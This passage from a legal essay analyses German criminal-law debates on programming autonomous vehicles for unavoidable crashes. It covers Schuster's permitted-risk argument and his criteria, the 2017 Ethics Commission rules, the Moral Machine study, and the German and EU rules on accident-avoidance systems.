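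Beck and Schuster reach different views on intention partly because they look at different acts. Selling a car that may kill someone can be negligent, but an instruction to hit a bystander is harder to describe as negligent, so Schuster's treatment of intention is more realistic for emergency algorithms. But Beck also thinks the permitted risk is lower for uninvolved people than for those who chose to use the car or deal with it. This is a problem for Schuster, because the swerve endangers a pedestrian on the pavement, who is the clearest example of an uninvolved person.

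### Mitsch's questions

Mitsch considers permitted risk the right way to explain why driverless cars are lawful, even if they will cause some deaths that § 34 cannot justify. He notes that the idea has met considerable opposition, and cites five publications in favour, including one by Schuster, and four against. He also thinks his colleagues have left many questions unanswered.

Several of Mitsch's objections concern § 34. Besides the lack of a present danger, he points out that writing the code creates a danger for the people towards whom the car will steer. Society could also avert the danger by keeping driverless cars off the road. Mitsch does not want this, but he wants lawyers to explain why it is not a milder means. A justified actor must also normally be aware of the danger, and the programmer has only imagined scenarios in mind. Schuster avoids these difficulties because he does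 not need § 34 if there is no offence to justify. But he faces the question of milder means again when he considers whether the programmer could refuse the work, and he answers it with figures for lives saved that apply only to driverless cars in general.

Schuster's approach also helps with Mitsch's question about when an attempt begins. An attempt requires an intention to do something that would be an offence. If the code creates only a permitted risk and the programmer knows how it works, the programmer has no such intention, so writing the code is not attempted manslaughter at any stage.

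The car's limited perception causes another problem. Mitsch imagines a car that must hit either a four-year-old who has run after a ball or the child's mother, who is signalling that it should hit her. A human driver could understand her and respect her wish. Mitsch thinks that her consent would justify injuring her and, together with necessity, even killing her. A driverless car would probably miss the signal and might hit the child. Schuster can reply that the law must judge the code by what it was likely to achieve when the programmer wrote it. This argument protects the programmer but does not show that hitting the child is the right result.

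Schuster has more difficulty with the victim's right of self-defence. In an example from Mitsch, a driverless car is heading for an unconscious man on the road and could avoid him only by killing a pedestrian on the left or right. A lorry driver sees this and rams the car, saving the man but killing the car's passengers. The lorry driver can escape punishment only if he was defending the man against a present, unlawful attack by a human being. The passengers may sleep or watch television, like people in a taxi, so their failure to intervene is not unlawful. Whoever started the journey is no longer controlling the car. Mitsch concludes that victims have no right of self-defence against driverless cars and are considerably worse off than in ordinary traffic.

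Schuster's approach does not restore this right, and may weaken it further. If the programmer created only a permitted risk, the car's movement is hard to describe as an unlawful attack by the programmer. Schuster wanted to avoid a justification partly because it would force the victim to tolerate the harm, but his alternative may help the victim little. In Joerden's example, the father whose child is on the footpath could probably still wreck an empty car, because the Civil Code allows people to damage a thing that endangers them or others (§ 228). That provision does not allow him to injure a car's occupants.

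## Whom may the car spare, according to Schuster, the Ethics Commission and the law?

Even a programmer who does not risk a homicide charge must decide whom the car should spare. Schuster's argument about risk limits the choice because it covers only rules that make everyone safer in advance. He proposes criteria for the decision, some of which he changed considerably between 2016 and 2023. During the same years, a federal Ethics Commission, the German parliament and the European Commission each laid down rules.

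### Schuster's criteria

In his Munich slides of May 2016, Schuster graded the criteria by how sure he was of them, from "certain" to "perhaps". The 2023 article discusses them again and adds another criterion, the degree of danger.

| Criterion | 2016 slides | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging property to avoid injuring people | Certain | Undisputed |
| Sparing the greatest number | Better than a random choice | The main aim |
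| Degree of danger | Not listed | Must count |
| Fault | Worth considering | Must count against a person |
| Children | Perhaps a preference | No penalty for fault |
| Helmets and similar protection | Worth considering | Arguments on both sides |
| Age and social status | Irrelevant | Irrelevant, like sex and profession |
| The car's occupants | Some preference probably desirable for the industry | Arguments on both sides |

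The rule about property comes first because it determines whether there is a dilemma. If the car can hit either a parked van or a person, the prohibitions on damaging property and on harming people are not equal and do not conflict in Schuster's sense.

When people are in danger, the car should give as many of them as possible a chance of being spared. The degree of danger matters as well as the number of people. Suppose one manoeuvre exposes three people to a 10 per cent risk of death each, and another exposes one person to a 90 per cent risk. The first would cause 0.3 deaths on average and the second 0.9, so the car should choose the first, even though it endangers more people. Schuster gives no such formula, but his criterion tends to support this reasoning.

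By 2023 he had become much firmer about fault. His example is a group of drunk people who run wantonly across the street. He thinks it unfair to make a lone, uninvolved person who has done nothing wrong suffer for their behaviour. This considerably limits when the car may swerve, since in such a case it would have to brake and stay on course even though more people might die. He does not say how serious the fault must be, or how many careless people would outweigh one careful person.

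His view on children changed the most. In 2016 he considered giving them a preference and cited § 828(2) of the Civil Code, under which children below ten are generally not liable for harm they cause in accidents with motor vehicles. In 2023 he cites the same provision only to exempt children from the penalty for fault. The provision fits this later use better, because it is a reason to keep protecting a seven-year-old who runs after a ball, but not a reason to prefer a careful child to a careful adult. The change also makes his position more consistent, because he now rejects any preference for the young or the old that increases the risk to others.

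Two of Schuster's criteria can conflict when one cyclist wears a helmet and another does not. The cyclist without a helmet is in greater danger, which is a reason to steer towards the other. But if cars did this, cyclists would have a reason not to wear helmets. Schuster takes this problem from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin and does not resolve it. However, his conclusion covers only algorithms that create no false incentives, which suggests that the car should ignore the helmet.

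Schuster would let a doctor with too few ventilators consider whether a patient has small children or works in medicine, but he would not let a car's program consider such things. His argument about risk can explain the difference, since a program that always favoured doctors would raise everyone else's risk in advance, while a single decision at a hospital would not.

Schuster reports two arguments for letting the car favour its occupants. Human drivers instinctively protect themselves, so society would lose nothing if cars did the same, and few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them. He cites the Daimler manager Christoph von Hugo, who leaned towards this view in an interview at the Paris Motor Show. The counterargument is that the occupants gain most from the new technology, and it seems unfair if they also pass the remaining risk on to outsiders. Schuster does not decide the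 question. He objects only to shifting danger, not to passive systems that soften a crash for the occupants.

### Can a car recognise fault?

A rule about fault works only if the car can identify who is at fault. Erb doubts that any sensor or computer will ever be able to do this, and the man lying in the road in Weigend's example could be drunk, ill or on duty. Schuster does not reply to either of them in his 2023 discussion of fault.

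He could limit the criterion to what a car can observe. A camera can detect that a pedestrian is crossing against a red light, and a map can show that the road is a motorway, where nobody should be walking. But this establishes only that someone broke a rule. The pedestrian may be fleeing from an attacker or have misread the signal because of poor eyesight. The exemption for children makes the task harder, since the car would have to tell a nine-year-old from a small adult in a fraction of a second.

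Schuster could also reply that the law must judge a program by its likely effect, so occasional errors do not matter. This reply works well for counting people, because a car that usually counts correctly still saves lives. It is weaker for fault, which Schuster wants the program to consider mainly because it is unfair to burden the innocent. A car that mistakes a heart attack victim for a drunk burdens an innocent person. The objection is therefore a strong reason to drop fault from the program or confine it to very clear cases, though it does not refute his whole approach.

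### The Ethics Commission's rules

The Ethics Commission on automated and connected driving (Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren, 2017) published twenty rules in June 2017. The transport minister had appointed the commission, and the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired it. Its fourteen members included executives of Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and the head of the German consumer federation. Eric Hilgendorf, Schuster's colleague in Würzburg, led the working group on unavoidable harm.

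Schuster's slides are older than the Commission, which first met on 30 September 2016. His reply to Joerden also appeared before the Commission's report, which cites Joerden's and Hilgendorf's chapters from the same volume but does not cite Schuster's at that point. His articles of 2019 and 2023 came after it. Some ideas that he and the Commission share may go back to Nida-Rümelin, who spoke to its members about dilemma situations in January 2017.

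The Ethics Commission's Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority and requires programmers to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The Commission knew that the rule could fail, since hitting a tanker lorry might cause a dangerous leak and other damage might cut off a whole city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would work in most cases. Schuster agrees with the rule.

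Rule 8 concerns true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. According to the Ethics Commission, these depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so nobody can standardise them clearly or program them in a way that is ethically beyond doubt. A court may excuse a human driver who kills one person to save several, but it judges afterwards, in light of all the circumstances, and a programmer cannot simply turn such a judgement into a general rule in advance. Schuster would agree that the law for drivers does not transfer to programmers. But rule 8 does not specify what the programmer should write, and the car will do something in a dilemma even if nobody has found an answer that is beyond doubt.

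Rule 9 contains four statements:

- Any classification of people by personal characteristics, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, is strictly off limits.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be acceptable".
- Those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

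The Ethics Commission and Schuster agree almost completely on personal characteristics. The preference for children that he considered in 2016 would have broken the Commission's rule against distinguishing people by such characteristics. His later exemption probably breaks it too if the program has to estimate a person's age.

The ban on offsetting is difficult to reconcile with the permission to reduce injuries. The Ethics Commission defends the permission much as Schuster does, and both draw a comparison with vaccination. The Commission argues that a program that minimises the number of victims need not violate human dignity, because the victims have not yet been identified, unlike in the switchman case or the hijacked aircraft. But the program must reduce every road user's risk to the same extent.

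The condition that everyone's risk must fall "to the same extent" is stricter than Schuster's, which is only that each person be better off. If driverless cars halved the risk for people who mostly walk and cut it by three quarters for people who mostly drive, both groups would be better off, but their risk would not have fallen to the same extent.

In the next paragraph of its report, the Ethics Commission takes back much of what the argument seemed to allow. It refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others, and it classifies every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. It sees room for a different answer only if several people are already in immediate danger and the aim is to save as many of them as possible. The Commission admits that its members did not finish this discussion or agree on every point, and it calls for further research.

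Schuster and the Commission clearly disagree about the pedestrian on the pavement. Schuster would let the car swerve if the people on the road had done nothing wrong and such a rule made everyone safer. The last statement of rule 9 forbids sacrificing uninvolved people, and the pedestrian is the most obvious example. In his 2023 summary of the Commission's position, Schuster mentions the ban on distinguishing people by personal characteristics and the permission to reduce injuries, and remarks that the Commission deliberately left the scope of this permission unclear. He leaves out the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the protection of uninvolved people, the two statements that count against his position.

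However, the report does not define who is uninvolved. A child playing beside the road clearly seems to be, but a cyclist in the next lane is taking part in traffic without having caused the emergency. The Ethics Commission discusses a car on a mountain road that must either drive off a cliff with its occupant or hit several children playing in the road. It worries that a programmer, rather than the occupant, would be making a decision about the occupant's life. It also says that self-protection does not automatically rank below the protection of uninvolved people, but insists that road users must not sacrifice uninvolved people. It never says which of these principles decides the cliff case.

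Schuster and the Ethics Commission also disagree about how to classify a death caused by a permissible algorithm. Schuster holds that it is not an offence. The Commission calls it a wrong but would not hold the manufacturer responsible if it had done everything reasonable to make the system safe. It compares the case to an airbag that kills someone by going off by mistake. The comparison is weak because nobody intends an airbag to misfire, whereas a car that follows its emergency algorithm is doing what its programmers told it to do.

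### What the Moral Machine can and cannot show

Schuster thinks dilemma situations should ideally end in the way the population finds most acceptable. His main evidence is the Moral Machine, an online experiment by US researchers whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car that could no longer avoid a fatal accident, and chose which of two groups should die. The groups differed in traits such as size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

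The great majority were willing to weigh lives by number. Most also considered whether people had obeyed the traffic rules and strongly tended to save children before old people, though this last tendency was weaker in Asia. Schuster found no significant difference between continental Europeans and Americans on these points, and asks whether there is a striking gap between German law and what citizens consider right.

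He calls the results an important indicator but follows them only in part. He accepts the preference for larger groups and for people who obey the rules, both of which were on his list two years before the results appeared. He rejects the preference for the young, although it was one of the strongest. Public acceptance therefore cannot be his test for choosing between criteria, and he says that they must also satisfy criminal and constitutional law.

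The Moral Machine experiment was limited to volunteers who had found its website, and they had to choose between two groups, without the option of answering that age should make no difference. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in a study published in 2020, most wanted the car to ignore age, sex and status. This fits Schuster's criteria much better than the original result. According to Schuster, later surveys on who should get a ventilator, including one of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries, produced results similar to the Moral Machine's but less clear.

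The participants also knew who would die, whereas a programmer can only estimate risks. Schäffner's *Unfallalgorithmen* (2024) treats crash algorithms as an ethical problem of distributing risk, which is closer to Schuster's argument than a choice between two certain deaths is. The experiment also did not cover whether a programmer deserves punishment or whether the victim would have to tolerate being hit.

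### What German law has required since 2021

Germany's federal government responded to the Ethics Commission with an action plan in August 2017 (Bundesregierung, 2017). The debate then turned to whether parliament should regulate dilemma situations itself. In *Tod durch Algorithmus*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) examined possible priority rules in light of fundamental rights, especially human dignity, and discussed what a statute would have to contain.

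The Act on Autonomous Driving came into force on 28 July 2021 and added provisions to the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG). It allows driverless vehicles to operate regularly on public roads, but only in areas the authorities have approved. A human "technical supervisor" can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre, but does not have to watch it constantly. In a sudden emergency, the outcome will therefore depend on the program.

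The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill behind the Act, sets out the rule for such emergencies in § 1e(2). The vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

1. Its design must aim at avoiding and reducing harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one of several different legal interests, it must consider their importance, with human life as the highest priority.
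3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give them any further weight according to personal characteristics.

Schuster's 2023 article appeared two years after the Act but does not discuss it. The second requirement matches his rule about property, and the third matches his rejection of age, sex and social status as criteria.

The law is less clear on whether the car may count lives. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the third requirement does not forbid counting. The first may even favour it, since five deaths are more harm than one. But parliament did not adopt the Ethics Commission's statement that programming to reduce injuries may be acceptable, nor its ban on offsetting victims or its protection of uninvolved people. The law's wording is compatible with Schuster's view but does not confirm it, and the constitutional ban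 on weighing lives still applies.

Both sides can find further support in § 1e(2). Schuster's opponents can point out that the vehicle must obey the traffic rules for drivers, which normally keep cars off the pavement. But the Bundesregierung also included a rule that the vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre proposed by the technical supervisor if it would endanger road users or uninvolved people. Parliament was evidently able to protect uninvolved people expressly, and a defender of Schuster could point out that the rule on unavoidable harm does not mention them. This argument is modest, because in a true dilemma the vehicle endangers someone whatever it does.

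Schuster's treatment of children is easier to challenge. Age is a personal characteristic on any ordinary reading, so the preference he considered in 2016 would be unlawful today. It is less clear whether the exemption from 2023 would be. Fault concerns what a person did, so a program might be allowed to consider it. But if an adult and a child make the same mistake and the program protects only the child, it treats them differently because of their age. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by ignoring fault, which would also answer Erb and Weigend.

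### The European rule

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a similar rule for the EU-wide approval of fully automated vehicles. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The regulation goes further than the German Act by also forbidding the system to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. Schuster had left this question open, and the car industry would have liked to give occupants priority.

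The regulation also says that the system should take account of how vulnerable road users are. It gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable users, so a car may presumably treat a cyclist differently from someone in a lorry. This criterion is close to Schuster's degree of danger. But applying it to individuals would conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics, because a frail old man is more vulnerable than a healthy young one.

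The regulation requires the system to avoid foreseeable collisions by braking or steering away, and to minimise the risk to occupants and other road users. Like the German Act, it does not specify whether five lives count for more than one. The European Commission defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a human driver in a comparable situation. This standard is close to Schuster's baseline, but an overall comparison would not meet the Ethics Commission's condition that everyone must benefit equally.

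In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended the definition of automated valet parking, among other things. In Germany, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) governs the approval and operation of autonomous vehicles. Parliament last amended it in May 2026.

In 2021 the German government expected that ordinary citizens would not own autonomous vehicles for the foreseeable future, and it gave shuttle buses as its main example. This matters for Schuster's claim that everyone benefits, because a bus on an approved route may carry many people past the same pavements every day. The people who live there could then face the risk of a swerve more often than others.

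### Does the Act protect programmers?

The new provisions in § 1e set conditions for an operating permit and do not provide a defence to homicide. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets these conditions, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt) then grants the permit. The rule on unavoidable harm contains nothing about criminal liability, and a permit does not mean that every instruction in the vehicle's program is lawful.

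The Act can still help a programmer indirectly. Schuster relies on permitted risk, and it is easier to call a risk permitted if parliament has allowed the vehicle on the road and required its system to reduce harm. A programmer who followed § 1e(2) could also argue that the state cannot demand an accident-avoidance system and then treat every death it causes as manslaughter. This argument is strong if the car brakes and stays in its lane, but weaker if it swerves into a pedestrian, because the Act neither requires nor clearly allows that manoeuvre.

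The requirements can also count against the programmer. A programmer who secretly made the car spare young people rather than old ones would break a condition of the licence and could hardly claim to have stayed within the permitted risk. Schuster would probably accept this, since he thinks such a preference falls outside his argument.

Parliament could try to settle the matter by expressly allowing cars to steer towards the smaller group. The Constitutional Court would then have to decide whether that law resembles the earlier one on hijacked aircraft. The Ethics Commission thought the two cases differ, but it still advised lawmakers to respect the court's ruling on the aircraft law.
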